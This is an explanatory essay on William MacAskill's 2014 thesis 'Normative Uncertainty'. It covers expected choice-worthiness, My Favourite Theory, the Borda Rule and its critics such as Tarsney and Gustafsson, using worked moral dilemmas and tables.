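# William MacAskill's Oxford thesis "Normative Uncertainty" (2014) and its arguments

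## What should you do when you do not know which moral theory is true?

William MacAskill's doctoral thesis in moral philosophy and decision theory, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), is about how a person should choose when she does not know which moral theory is true, though she may know all the relevant facts. In one of its opening examples, a person can spend £20 on dinner at a good Indian restaurant or on four insecticide-treated bednets that would protect eight children against malaria. She may know exactly what the nets would do but not whether she must give up the dinner, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. MacAskill calls this normative uncertainty, as distinct from empirical uncertainty about what will happen. He argues that a person should handle both kinds in the same way, by considering both how likely each theory is and how much is at stake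 according to that theory.

MacAskill submitted the thesis at St Anne's College, Oxford, in February 2014, four years after writing a BPhil thesis on moral uncertainty. John Broome and Krister Bykvist supervised it, and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, especially helped him. Several chapters became papers in *Mind*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, includes much of the thesis in revised form.

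### The framework

The thesis describes each decision by a person, a time, the options open to her, the moral theories she takes seriously, and her credence in each theory. A credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and her credences add up to 1. An option can include her motives and intentions as well as the outward act, since motives and intentions matter on some theories.

Each moral theory ranks the options by choice-worthiness, which is how strongly the theory favours an option, all things considered. The ranking covers self-interest as well as duties to others, which matters when deciding how much to give to charity. A theory permits an option if it ranks no other option higher.

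Moral theories differ in how much information their rankings contain. A merely ordinal theory puts the options in order, but it gives no meaning to how much better one option is than another. Any set of numbers that preserves the order represents the theory equally well. A cardinal theory also fixes the ratios between differences in choice-worthiness, so one wrong act can be three times as far below an innocent act as another wrong act is. Multiplying all of a cardinal theory's numbers by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, preserves these ratios, so the new numbers represent the same theory.

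MacAskill then introduces a second ranking of options by their appropriateness, meaning how good each is to choose given one's uncertainty about which theory is true. Metanormativism is the view that there are norms of appropriateness. He prefers "appropriate" to "ought" partly because appropriateness comes in degrees, and partly because the word leaves open whether these norms belong to rationality or something else.

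His central proposal is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, or MEC. Where C(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choice-worthiness of option A on that theory, the expected choice-worthiness of A is

EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A).

The appropriate options are those for which this sum is highest. The rule applies only if every theory being considered is cardinal and their units are comparable. MacAskill has separate proposals for theories that only rank options and for theories whose units are not comparable.

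### Two cases that motivate the view

Jane is at dinner and can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto. She would enjoy them equally. She thinks it likely that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case the two dishes are equally choice-worthy, but she also finds it plausible that animal welfare does have moral value. The risotto is better on one view and worse on neither, so in decision theory terms it dominates the foie gras. MacAskill thinks it is very clear that Jane ought, in some sense, to order the risotto. That sense of "ought" must then depend on her uncertainty.

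His second case adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Frank Jackson. In an example like Jackson's, a doctor named Susan has a patient with one of two equally likely conditions. Two of her drugs would each cure one condition completely but kill the patient if he has the other. A third would almost cure him either way. Susan knows the third drug is not the best one, but giving either of the others would be reckless.

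MacAskill then changes the example so that Susan is uncertain about morality rather than medicine. She now has one vial of a drug and three patients: Greg, who is human, and two chimpanzees, Harold and Harry. The whole vial would cure either Greg or both chimpanzees. If she splits it among all three, Greg recovers to 99% of full health and each chimpanzee to 50%. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it matters as much as human welfare.

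| Option | Chimpanzee welfare has no value (50%) | Chimpanzee welfare counts equally (50%) | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all to Greg | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B: split the drug | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| C: all to Harold and Harry | 0 | 200 | 100 |

The thesis mistakenly prints 0 for option A in the second column. Curing Greg is still worth 100 if chimpanzees also matter. With the printed figure, the expected value of A would be 50, and the verdict would be the same.

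Splitting the drug (B) is not the best option under either theory, but it falls short of the best by only one unit whichever theory is true, whereas A and C each have an even chance of falling short by 100. Susan can therefore be certain that B is wrong, in the first-order sense, and still have good reason to choose it. MacAskill also uses the case to argue against Jacob Ross, who in 2006 had framed the problem as deciding which ethical theories to accept. Susan has no theory to accept here, because the option she should choose is wrong under both of hers.

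MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, simplified the case to one woman and one chimpanzee. Giving the woman the full dose would leave her at half of full health (50), giving it to the chimpanzee would cure it completely (100), and splitting it would give each of them 49. The split is worth 98 if both patients' welfare counts fully and 49 if only the woman's does. If these two views are equally likely, the split has an expected value of 73.5, compared with 50 for either alternative.

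### Rules that look only at probability

A simpler approach would be to act on the theory one thinks most likely to be true. MacAskill calls this My Favourite Theory and finds it in a 1996 paper by Edward Gracely. Its fullest defence is Gustafsson and Torpman's *In defence of my favourite theory* (2014). They argue that it gives consistent choices over time without comparing value between theories, while its main rivals either need such comparisons or lead to inconsistent choices.

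Two of MacAskill's objections to following one's favourite theory can be met by amending the rule. The first concerns ties. Suppose John divides his credence evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view, and that permission from either is enough. He may then sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. The second objection is that the rule ignores dominance. If the favourite theory permits two options and a less likely theory forbids one of them, the rule treats them as equally good, even though only one is certainly permissible. Gustafsson and Torpman avoid both results by adding two clauses, which make the rule less simple. When theories are tied, a person may not follow one that she has violated more recently than the others. When her favourite theory is indifferent between options, she defers to the next most credible theory, and so on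 down the list.

MacAskill thinks the main problem with My Favourite Theory is that its verdicts depend on how theories are counted, a problem he credits to Ord. Suppose Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 40% credence in a non-consequentialist theory that forbids the killing and 60% in hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires it, so under My Favourite Theory she should kill. She then learns that hedonistic utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms and gives each of them 30%. Both forms require the killing, so she is still 60% confident that it is right. But the non-consequentialist theory is now the one she finds most likely, so under My Favourite Theory she should not kill.

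Gustafsson and Torpman reply with a criterion for counting theories. Two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if the decision-maker is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different things. MacAskill answers that on this criterion almost everyone has a tiny credence in any given theory. Tracy, for example, must choose between a larger total benefit unequally shared (A) and a slightly smaller one equally shared (B). She has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Because she is unsure how much more it matters, she divides that 98% equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism. All 98 favour B, but they disagree in some very rare cases, so the criterion counts them as separate theories. Utilitarianism is then her most credible theory, and under the rule she must choose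 A, which she is 98% sure is wrong.

Gustafsson later proposed a coarser rule. Under this rule, you sort theories into classes whose members are comparable with one another, follow the class in which you have the most credence, and maximise expected choice-worthiness within it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that if none of Tracy's theories are comparable, utilitarianism wins again with 2% of her credence. But if the 98 versions of prioritarianism are comparable with each other, they form one class with 98% of her credence, and the rule gives the sensible verdict. Gustafsson himself has since argued against My Favourite Theory (2022).

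Tracy's case suggests comparing options instead of theories. My Favourite Option is the rule of choosing the option most likely to be permissible. Its verdicts don't depend on how theories are counted, and it avoids the problems in both Sophie's and Tracy's cases. MacAskill first objects that a trader could exploit someone who follows it. For example, Ursula has nearly equal credence in three theories, which rank four options as follows:

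| Theory | Her credence | Ranking, best option first |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 33% | A, A′, B, C |
| T2 | 33% | B, C, A, A′ |
| T3 | 34% | C, A, A′, B |

Ursula starts with A. She trades A for C because C is better on T2 and T3, then trades C for B because B is better on T1 and T2. Finally, she trades B for A′ because A′ is better on T1 and T3. But A′ is worse than A on all three theories. This is a value pump, the moral counterpart of a series of trades that drains someone's money.

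The standard defence is that Ursula can foresee the trades. If she knows that accepting B will lead to A′, she will stop at C, which she prefers to A′. MacAskill replies with a harder case due to Włodek Rabinowicz, in which there are three rounds and the trader repeats any offer that she refuses. If she refuses C in the first round, she will accept it in the second and exchange it for B in the third. If she accepts C at once, she will go on to take B and then A′. Her first choice is therefore in effect between ending with B and ending with A′, and under the rule she prefers A′. So she accepts C and is pumped, even though she foresees every trade.

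MacAskill regards this as a problem for the rule, though perhaps not a fatal one. The 2020 book drops the objection, which would have been awkward to press because the book concedes that its own account can produce intransitive choices across situations.

His main objection is that both rules ignore how much is at stake. Neither can recommend that Susan split the drug, because no theory she believes in ranks that option first. MacAskill and Ord added a case with only two options. Someone has 51% credence that there is no moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, and 49% credence that there is. She could seriously harm many people to prevent slightly greater harm to others. If there is no difference, refraining is a minor wrong, but if there is one, causing the harm is a grave wrong. (The printed table swaps the two rows, but the argument depends on this reading.) Under both rules,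 she should cause the harm. The case is persuasive provided that the severity of wrongs can be compared across theories, which defenders of My Favourite Theory deny.

### The analogy with empirical uncertainty

These cases support what MacAskill calls comparativism, the view that stakes and probabilities both matter, but they do not show that a person should combine the two by taking an average. To support averaging, he turns to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under empirical uncertainty, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability.

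People can be uncertain about many kinds of propositions, whether necessary or contingent, knowable by reflection or only by observation, about biology or any other subject. None of these differences seems to affect which decision rule a person should use. MacAskill argues that it would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral propositions alone.

MacAskill supports this point with a case in which empirical and moral uncertainty are hard to tell apart. Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether this is because she lacks facts about what chickens can experience or because she lacks a view about which attributes make something a person in the moral sense. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different treatment, Sophie might have to put considerable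 effort into finding out which kind she has before she could order her meal, which MacAskill finds bizarre.

MacAskill's conclusion depends on which decision theory is right for empirical uncertainty. He does not try to prove that expected utility theory is correct, and he is open to Lara Buchak's alternative, which allows a person to give extra weight to the worse possibilities. If a risk-averse rule like hers is right for empirical uncertainty, then the matching rule is right for moral uncertainty. Averaging is the default for moral uncertainty only because it is the default for empirical uncertainty. Because he treats the two kinds of uncertainty alike, he can also treat theories with infinite stakes as a general problem for decision theory rather than one specific to morals.

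MacAskill and Ord argue that probabilities can apply to moral truths even though such truths, if there are any, are usually taken to be necessary. They give the example of a bet that pays $10 if the 1,000th digit of π is a 7. What the digit is is a matter of necessity, but a person who has not worked it out should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to $1 for the bet.

### Does moral uncertainty bear on what one ought to do?

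All of this assumes metanormativism, the view that there are norms for how to act under moral uncertainty. MacAskill says he aims more to explore this view than to defend it at length, and he offers little in its defence beyond the cases of Jane and Susan. Several philosophers reject it. They think a person ought to do what the true moral theory requires, regardless of her doubts about which theory that is.

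Brian Weatherson argues from a case about self-interest. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows that the art is beautiful and that it will leave him cold. He thinks it unlikely, but possible, that appreciating beauty is good for him in itself. Stopping has no downside, so it dominates walking straight home, yet Weatherson thinks that Bob makes no mistake by walking straight home. MacAskill replies that stopping does have a downside, since Bob could spend the time on something he enjoys. If Bob instead had two equally long routes home, one of them past great architecture, that route does seem the better choice. MacAskill adds the case of Charlie, who is fairly confident that only pleasure makes a life go well. Charlie can enter a machine that would make his experience slightly more pleasant but deprive him of real friendship and achievement. Plugging in seems too risky,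 even if he happens to be right about pleasure.

Weatherson also objects that a good person cares about things like suffering and promises, and that caring about rightness as such is a kind of fetish. The thesis does not discuss this objection, but the 2020 book gives it more space than any other. MacAskill and colleagues hold that a conscientious person cares both about rightness and about things like suffering and promises. They also point out that Weatherson allows someone to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or free riding. A person unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice can then have a reason to avoid displaying it, which is already a response to moral uncertainty.

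Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, considers a person who is 90% sure that an act is required, though not very important, and 10% sure that it is deeply wrong. Harman argues that she should do the act if it is in fact required, even though it is natural to think that she should hold back. Otherwise, in Harman's view, strongly holding a false moral belief would excuse terrible acts. The thesis discusses Harman only in a note, where MacAskill remarks that the two sides seem to be talking past each other, because the critics attack a moral "ought" while most defenders mean a rational one.

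That remark removes some of the disagreement but does not address the point about blame. According to the book, certainty alone never excuses anyone. Hitler would be to blame even if he had been certain that he was right. Susan has an excuse because she did her best with all the evidence she had and then chose the option that avoided a grave wrong. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, instead ties the relevant "ought" to the credences a person should have on her evidence, not the ones she actually has. A fanatic's unfounded certainty then has no bearing on what he ought to do. This reply seems more secure, but it makes the norm harder to follow, since people can be wrong about what their evidence supports.

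Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, calls the search for a theory of this kind doomed. He argues in part that the reasons for wanting a theory of choice under empirical uncertainty do not apply to moral uncertainty. Empirical facts can be inaccessible even in principle, and blameless ignorance of them excuses, whereas moral facts are accessible in principle and ignorance of them arguably does not excuse. MacAskill and Ord do not discuss Hedden, but the bet on π is relevant to his point about accessibility, though not to his point about blame. The digit is also accessible in principle, yet a person who has not worked it out still needs a way to decide.

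There is also a threat of regress, because a person who is unsure which moral theory is true can be unsure how to act on that uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people can think through only a few levels, so nobody is uncertain at every level. They add that any theory of rational choice faces the same difficulty.

*Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017), which comes from outside the group, gives perhaps the clearest positive account of why these norms exist. It derives the requirements of practical rationality from a person's beliefs about the objective value of her options. If this account is right, her moral beliefs, including partial ones, must affect what it is rational for her to do. A critic can accept this and still hold that what she morally ought to do is a separate question.

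### Is the rule too demanding?

Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries must give a large part of their income to the very poor, and that failing to do so is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Many people reject the argument, but few can be certain it is wrong, and everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible. Giving therefore seems to dominate keeping the money, just as the risotto dominated the foie gras. Weatherson hinted that such a striking result counts against the principle behind it, and Barry and Tomlin developed the objection at length in *Moral uncertainty and permissibility* (2016).

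MacAskill first replies that the objection counts the same consideration twice. If a moral theory is too demanding, that is a reason to have less credence in it, and MEC already takes the lower credence into account, so the theory's demandingness should not also count against MEC. He also finds it odd to object that a theory of rationality, if MEC is one, requires too much sacrifice.

His second reply is that the dominance argument leaves out a person's reasons to benefit herself, which count toward choice-worthiness along with all her other reasons. Someone who rejects Singer's argument should have some credence in the view that she ought, all things considered, to spend the money on herself or her family. Giving is slightly wrong on that view, so it no longer dominates, and whether she should give depends on her credences and the stakes.

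MacAskill roughly estimates how much credence in Singer's view a person needs before she should give. In 2014 it cost about $3,400 to save a child's life through an effective charity. According to common sense, a well-off person must pay that much to rescue a drowning child, and MacAskill thinks she must pay it even for a one-in-ten chance of success. This suggests that the stakes if Singer is right are at least ten times the stakes if he is wrong, so a person with at least 10% credence in his view should give. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, the intuition that she must pay is much less certain. The ratio may therefore be below 100, in which case someone with less than 1% credence may keep the money.

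This shows that no two-line argument leads from moral uncertainty to giving. But MEC can still be demanding, because it requires the gift from anyone with a 10% credence in Singer's conclusion, which is not unusual among people who have studied the argument. For credences between 1% and 10%, these figures don't determine whether MEC requires the gift.

Many people would say that large gifts are supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. The thesis sets aside theories that include supererogation, but MacAskill and Ord consider them and find that most accounts of it do not change a theory's ranking of options, so MEC can be applied as before. The hard case is a theory on which there is more reason to choose one of two permissible options. They suggest ranking that option higher. A person whose theory treats giving this way would then have a further reason to give, even if she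 is sure it is not her duty.

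## How can theories that only rank options be counted?

MEC can't average the values of options under a merely ordinal theory, because the theory ranks options without fixing how much better one is than another. MacAskill's example is Kant's ethics, on which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and failing to help. The numbers 0, −1 and −2 fit this order, but so do 0, −1 and −1,000. A person with some credence in Kant's theory would get very different averages from the two sets, and nothing in the theory favours one set over the other.

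Other theories get their scale from how they rank risky options. Suppose a form of utilitarianism treats saving one person for certain as just as good as a 50% chance of saving two others. On that theory, the difference in value between saving nobody and saving one person equals the difference between saving one and saving two. This method works for any theory whose ranking of risky options satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. It fails for a theory that evaluates acts only by their actual outcomes, because such a theory does not rank risky options. It can also fail for theories close to common sense, since common-sense judgements about risk sometimes violate the axioms.

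MacAskill and colleagues add that Kant's ethics breaks the axiom of continuity, which requires that for any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as choice-worthy as the middle one. But a theory can break this axiom without being merely ordinal. It could put every murder below every lie, whatever the odds, and still specify how much worse one lie is than another.

### Theories as voters

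Earlier writers mostly assumed that a person who cannot average over her theories can only follow the one she finds most likely. MacAskill instead borrows from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century. When voters rank candidates in an election, their ballots do not show how strongly they feel. A morally uncertain person is in a similar position if her theories only rank her options.

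The analogy is not perfect. Voters usually count equally, but a person finds some theories more likely than others, so MacAskill weights each theory's vote by her credence in it. Social choice theorists also tend to assume that all voters supply the same kind of information, but one person may take both Kant's ethics and a cardinal theory seriously. MacAskill leaves such mixtures for his next chapter and assumes here that every theory is merely ordinal. Finally, voters can lie about their preferences to get a better result, a problem that doesn't arise with theories. This helps his case, because critics often dismiss his preferred method for inviting tactical voting.

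In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) use a related political analogy. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it, and they hold that the person should do whatever the parliament would decide.

### The Borda Rule

In a case called Judge, Julia must give a verdict on Smith, who is on trial for murder and whom she firmly believes to be innocent. A crowd outside wants him convicted and will riot if he goes free, causing several deaths. She can find him guilty (A), call for a retrial (B) or find him innocent (C). A retrial would clear him later, when a riot is much less likely. She has credence in three theories:

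| Theory | Her credence | Ranking, best option first |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | A, B, C |
| A form of common-sense morality | 34% | B, C, A |
| A deontological theory | 31% | C, B, A |

Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, Julia should find Smith guilty. MacAskill thinks she should call for a retrial. A retrial is almost as likely as a guilty verdict to be the best option, and she is certain that it is at least the second best, whereas she is 65% confident that a guilty verdict is the worst. MacAskill objects that both rules consider only which option each theory ranks first. His earlier objection, that they ignore the stakes, does not apply here because these theories give no information about stakes.

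The Borda Rule uses each theory's whole ranking. An option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Its total is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the credence in that theory. The option with the highest total is the most appropriate.

If no theory ranks two options equally, counting only the options below each one gives the same order. The retrial then scores (35 × 1) + (34 × 2) + (31 × 1) = 134, finding Smith innocent scores 96, and finding him guilty scores 70.

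### Why not a Condorcet method?

Most voting theorists prefer Condorcet methods, which compare every pair of options. One option beats another if the person deciding thinks it more likely to be the better of the two. If one option beats all the others, a Condorcet method always chooses it. In Julia's case that option is the retrial, which beats a guilty verdict by 65 to 35 and an innocent verdict by 69 to 31.

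The Borda Rule amounts to adding up the margins of these contests. MacAskill compares it to judging a tennis tournament by points. If one player narrowly beats everyone, and another narrowly loses to her but beats everyone else easily, Condorcet's approach favours the first player and Borda's the second. MacAskill finds neither answer obviously right, so he does not think a rule must follow Condorcet to be acceptable.

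Often no option beats all the others. In Hiring Decision, Jason must choose among three applicants. A is a single mother with no other prospects, B is a privileged graduate with the best qualifications, and C is a young black man from a poor background who has other work options. Jason has 30% credence in a virtue theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in a non-consequentialist theory that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in a consequentialist theory that ranks them C, A, B. So A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30.

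A simple Condorcet method called Simpson-Kramer deals with such cycles by choosing the option whose worst defeat is smallest, which here is C. The Borda Rule also chooses C, with 110 points to 100 for A and 90 for B. MacAskill thinks C is clearly the right answer. The three rankings are the same cycle started from different points, so the one with the most credence should prevail.

MacAskill rejects Condorcet methods because they violate Updating Consistency, the condition that becoming more confident in a theory should never make the ranking of options by appropriateness worse according to that theory. In an interview, *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, he calls this the key reason for preferring the Borda Rule to other voting systems.

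He shows the problem with a case called Tactical Decisions. Jane, a military commander, must take aid to a distant town through enemy territory. There are 100 soldiers on each side. She has four options:

- A: bomb a hospital as a distraction, which kills ten civilians but spares every soldier.
- B: bomb an ammunition factory, which kills ten engineers and leaves 90 soldiers alive on each side.
- C: go in moderately armed, with 75 survivors on each side.
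- D: arm her troops heavily, so that 95 of them survive and all the enemy soldiers die.

She has credence in five theories, and then she hears new arguments for T5:

| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking, best option first |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/19 | A, B, C, D |
| T2: consequentialism that ignores enemy soldiers' deaths | 3/16 | 3/19 | D, A, B, C |
| T3: mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/19 | D, A, C, B |
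| T4: moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/19 | B, C, D, A |
| T5: thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 4/19 | C, D, B, A |

(The body of the thesis swaps the new credences in T1 and T5, but its footnotes use the ones shown here. With the swapped figures, B and C would tie under Simpson-Kramer.)

Before the change, Simpson-Kramer chooses D, whose worst defeat is 10/16, compared with 11/16 for A and B and 12/16 for C. Afterwards it chooses B, whose worst defeat is 11/19, compared with 12/19 for C, 13/19 for D and 14/19 for A. T5 ranks B below D, so Jane's increased confidence in T5 has led the method to choose an option that is worse according to T5.

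MacAskill cites a 1988 proof by the economist Hervé Moulin that every Condorcet method has the equivalent flaw in elections. Under the Borda Rule, Jane's best option changes from A, which T5 ranks last, to D, which T5 ranks second.

### Two conditions that lead to the Borda Rule

The Borda Rule satisfies Updating Consistency because it is a scoring rule, which gives options points for their place in each ranking and adds them up. Extra credence in a theory gives that theory's points more weight. An option that is already ahead of another overall therefore stays ahead if the theory also ranks it higher.

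MacAskill cites Moulin for the stronger claim that only scoring rules satisfy the equivalent condition in elections. The claim as stated in the thesis cannot be right for moral uncertainty, because My Favourite Theory also satisfies Updating Consistency. Raising one's credence in a theory either leaves the old favourite in place or makes that theory the new favourite. If the old favourite and the theory that gains credence both rank A above B, My Favourite Theory ranks A above B before and after the change. Updating Consistency therefore counts against Condorcet methods, but MacAskill still needs cases like Julia's to rule out My Favourite Theory.

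My Favourite Option is a scoring rule that gives points only for first place. MacAskill excludes it by requiring every place to earn more points than the one below. Many scales still meet this requirement, such as 5, 1 and 0 points for three options, or 3, 2 and 0.

To choose among them he adds a condition called Cancellation, which says that if a person thinks, for every pair of options, that each is equally likely to be the better one, all her options are equally appropriate. Suppose she divides her credence evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A. A and C score highest on the 5-1-0 scale, and B scores highest on the 3-2-0 scale, so both scales violate Cancellation. H. Peyton Young proved in 1974 that the Borda Rule is the only scoring rule that satisfies the electoral version of this condition.

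A cautious person might still prefer B in this example, since neither theory ranks it last. MacAskill replies that this is like risk aversion, and that someone who is risk-neutral when maximising expected choice-worthiness should be risk-neutral here too. This seems to me the weakest step in his argument, because risk neutrality is about how to weigh the sizes of differences in choice-worthiness. Merely ordinal theories have no such sizes, so neither ranking places B halfway between best and worst. MacAskill also supported risk neutrality only on the condition that it is right for empirical uncertainty.

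### What happens when an option is split in two?

The Borda Rule counts options, so its result can depend on how one divides them up. MacAskill illustrates this with a version of the trolley problem suggested by the philosopher Graham Oddie. A runaway train is heading towards five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person, or push a large man onto the track to stop it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking the switch first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30% credence in each of two Kantian theories that rank doing nothing first. One ranks flicking the switch and pushing equally, and the other ranks flicking the switch above pushing.

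Now suppose she can flick the switch either to the left or to the right, with the same result. The Borda scores change as follows:

| Option | One way to flick the switch | Two ways to flick the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 60 |
| Flick the switch | 50 | 50 for each way |
| Push the man | −90 | −160 |

Sophie should flick the switch if it can move in only one direction, but do nothing if it can move in two. MacAskill admits that this objection would be devastating if it succeeded.

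His answer, which he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt, is to give each option a size instead of counting it as one. He uses a measure, which works like land area in that the parts of a divided field add up to the whole. An option's score on a theory is the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If Sophie's three original options each have size 1/3, the scores are 13⅓ for doing nothing, 16⅔ for the switch and −30 for pushing. Dividing the switch option into two halves of size 1/6 leaves these scores unchanged. A measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options, because infinitely many sizes can have a finite sum.

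This solves the splitting problem, but it requires a way to measure the size of each option. MacAskill mentions several possible measures, including ones based on the positions and velocities of all particles, the length of the shortest description of a world, and the probabilities a person would assign before having any evidence. He does not choose between them, and says that an intuitive sense of size is enough in practice.

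MacAskill says his argument would work equally well if the three options in the trolley case had unequal sizes. That is true of the splitting problem, but the sizes still affect which option wins. If the sizes add up to 1, flicking the switch beats doing nothing only when pushing the man has a size above 2/7. Suppose pushing has size 1/4 and the others have size 3/8 each. Then doing nothing scores 12.5 and flicking the switch scores 10. So Sophie would need to know how much of the space of possibilities pushing takes up, even though no theory she believes in ranks it first.

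### What happens when an option disappears?

In Hiring Decision, Jason should hire C. But if A withdraws, B beats C by 60 to 40 and Jason should hire B, although nothing about B or C has changed.

This is an instance of a general problem in voting theory. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of apparently reasonable conditions. One condition is that the collective ranking of two candidates should depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Some theorists relax that condition. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, reports that Eric Maskin considers Arrow's conditions too strict and weakens this one.

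MacAskill states the theorem with a different condition, which he calls Contraction Consistency and finds more plausible. It requires that removing losing options not change which options win. The Borda Rule violates this condition in Jason's case. MacAskill replies that every voting system endorsed in the literature violates it too, so the violation is no reason to prefer one of them to the Borda Rule. He argues that it could only be a reason to give up on voting as a model for moral uncertainty.

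He also argues that we should expect such violations. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If someone argues for B because it beats C, one can reply that the same reasoning favours A over B and C over A. Once A is unavailable, that reply no longer works. MacAskill compares this with a common view about helping people, on which one should cure many broken arms before one case of AIDS, and a huge number of headaches before the broken arms, but never the headaches before the case of AIDS. Which group to help then depends on who else needs help.

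The comparison shows that a sensible view can violate the condition, but the person with AIDS in the medical case has a claim that it would be disrespectful to ignore, and theories have no such claims. Jason wants to know whether B or C is better given his doubts, and it is hard to see why A's application should affect the answer.

### The paper in *Mind* and Tarsney's reply

MacAskill published a version of this chapter in *Mind* in 2016. The paper offers the Borda Rule as an answer both to merely ordinal theories and to the lack of comparisons between theories. As Tarsney notes in *Vive la Différence?*, it focuses on people who have credence only in ordinal theories, though its framing might suggest that the rule also covers cardinal theories whose units are not comparable. The narrower focus matches the thesis, which uses Variance Voting for those cardinal theories. The Borda Rule could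 be applied to them, since they also rank options, but it would discard their information about the size of the differences between options.

The paper also lists more formal advantages of the Borda Rule than the chapter does. For example, the rule never chooses an option that loses to every other option, and it never puts an option that beats all the others in last place. A later article, *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, examines Borda voting as a way to decide which moral beliefs AI systems should follow when people in a society disagree.

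In 2019 Tarsney replied in *Mind* with two objections and an alternative. One objection is that the Borda Rule treats ordinal theories as if they were cardinal. Counting places makes some sense in an election, because a candidate's place on a ballot may roughly indicate how much the voter likes her. But a merely ordinal theory has no strengths of preference to estimate, so Tarsney asks why third-from-last place should be worth exactly twice as much as second-from-last. The treatment of ties makes this problem worse, because the thesis rescales each theory's Borda scores to have equal variance, and a bare ranking has no variance.

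MacAskill has a fairly good answer for rankings without ties. The Borda Rule needs only the person's credence that each option is better than each other option, and both Updating Consistency and Cancellation concern only rankings and credences. Borda scores rise in equal steps because every pairwise contest gets the same weight, so the steps need not represent anything hidden in the theories. Tarsney later conceded that the charge of arbitrariness is "hard to make stick" and that Borda scores are a particularly natural way to turn ranks into numbers. This still leaves unexplained why contests with a third option should affect the choice between two others. Tarsney thinks this makes sense only if the scores represent hidden strengths.

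Tarsney also objects that there may be no natural measure over options, and that the proposed measures could make the rule depend on irrelevant facts. The 2/7 threshold in the trolley case shows why this is the more damaging of his objections. If the size of an option reflects how many ways there are to carry it out, a narrower gap in the railing could make pushing the man a smaller option and change whether Sophie should flick the switch. MacAskill cannot simply drop the measure, because the splitting problem would return.

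Tarsney's alternative is a Condorcet method called the McKelvey uncovered set. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. A person may choose any option that nothing covers. Duggan (2011), in *Uncovered Sets*, distinguishes three main definitions of an uncovered set, but they agree when no two options tie in a pairwise contest. The only case here with such a tie is the one where Sophie has two equivalent ways to flick the switch.

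The method does well on several of MacAskill's cases. Under it, Julia should call for a retrial and Sophie should do nothing. Doing nothing beats each alternative by 60 to 40 however many ways the switch moves, so the method needs no measure here. In Tactical Decisions, it first allows A, B and D. After Jane becomes more confident in T5, it allows A, C and D, so B is replaced by C, the option T5 ranks first. This case, which counted against Simpson-Kramer, therefore does not count against the uncovered set, though Tarsney claims only that his method mostly avoids MacAskill's objection.

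The main drawback of the uncovered set is that it often leaves the choice open. In Hiring Decision, every applicant beats one rival and loses to the other, so Jason may hire any of them, including the two MacAskill thinks are clearly worse choices. The uncovered set also makes the choice between B and C depend on whether A applies, because if A withdraws, only B is acceptable. It only separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones, so it does not provide the degrees of appropriateness that MacAskill wanted.

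The Borda Rule's advantage on Updating Consistency is also smaller than it first appears. Tarsney argues that MacAskill's full theory violates that condition once it includes empirical uncertainty and comparable cardinal theories. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that the Borda Rule can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory. For a person whose theories are all merely ordinal, the choice is between the Borda Rule, which nearly always gives an answer but requires a measure of each option's size, and a rule that requires only the rankings and credences but sometimes gives no guidance.

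## How can the stakes of one theory be compared with those of another?

MEC requires theories to be cardinal and to share a unit. But each theory's unit is arbitrary, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a one-unit difference on one theory is larger than a one-unit difference on another. A claim that it is larger, smaller or equal is called an intertheoretic comparison.

Some philosophers think that comparing stakes across theories makes no sense. James Hudson argued that a person who is unsure whether only pleasure or only self-realisation has value can have no common measure for the two, because she is certain that one of them is worthless. MacAskill replies that people make such comparisons all the time. For example, it seems plainly true that breaking a promise to a dying person is much more seriously wrong on ordinary non-consequentialist theories than on hedonistic utilitarianism.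 He concludes that some theories are comparable and others probably are not.

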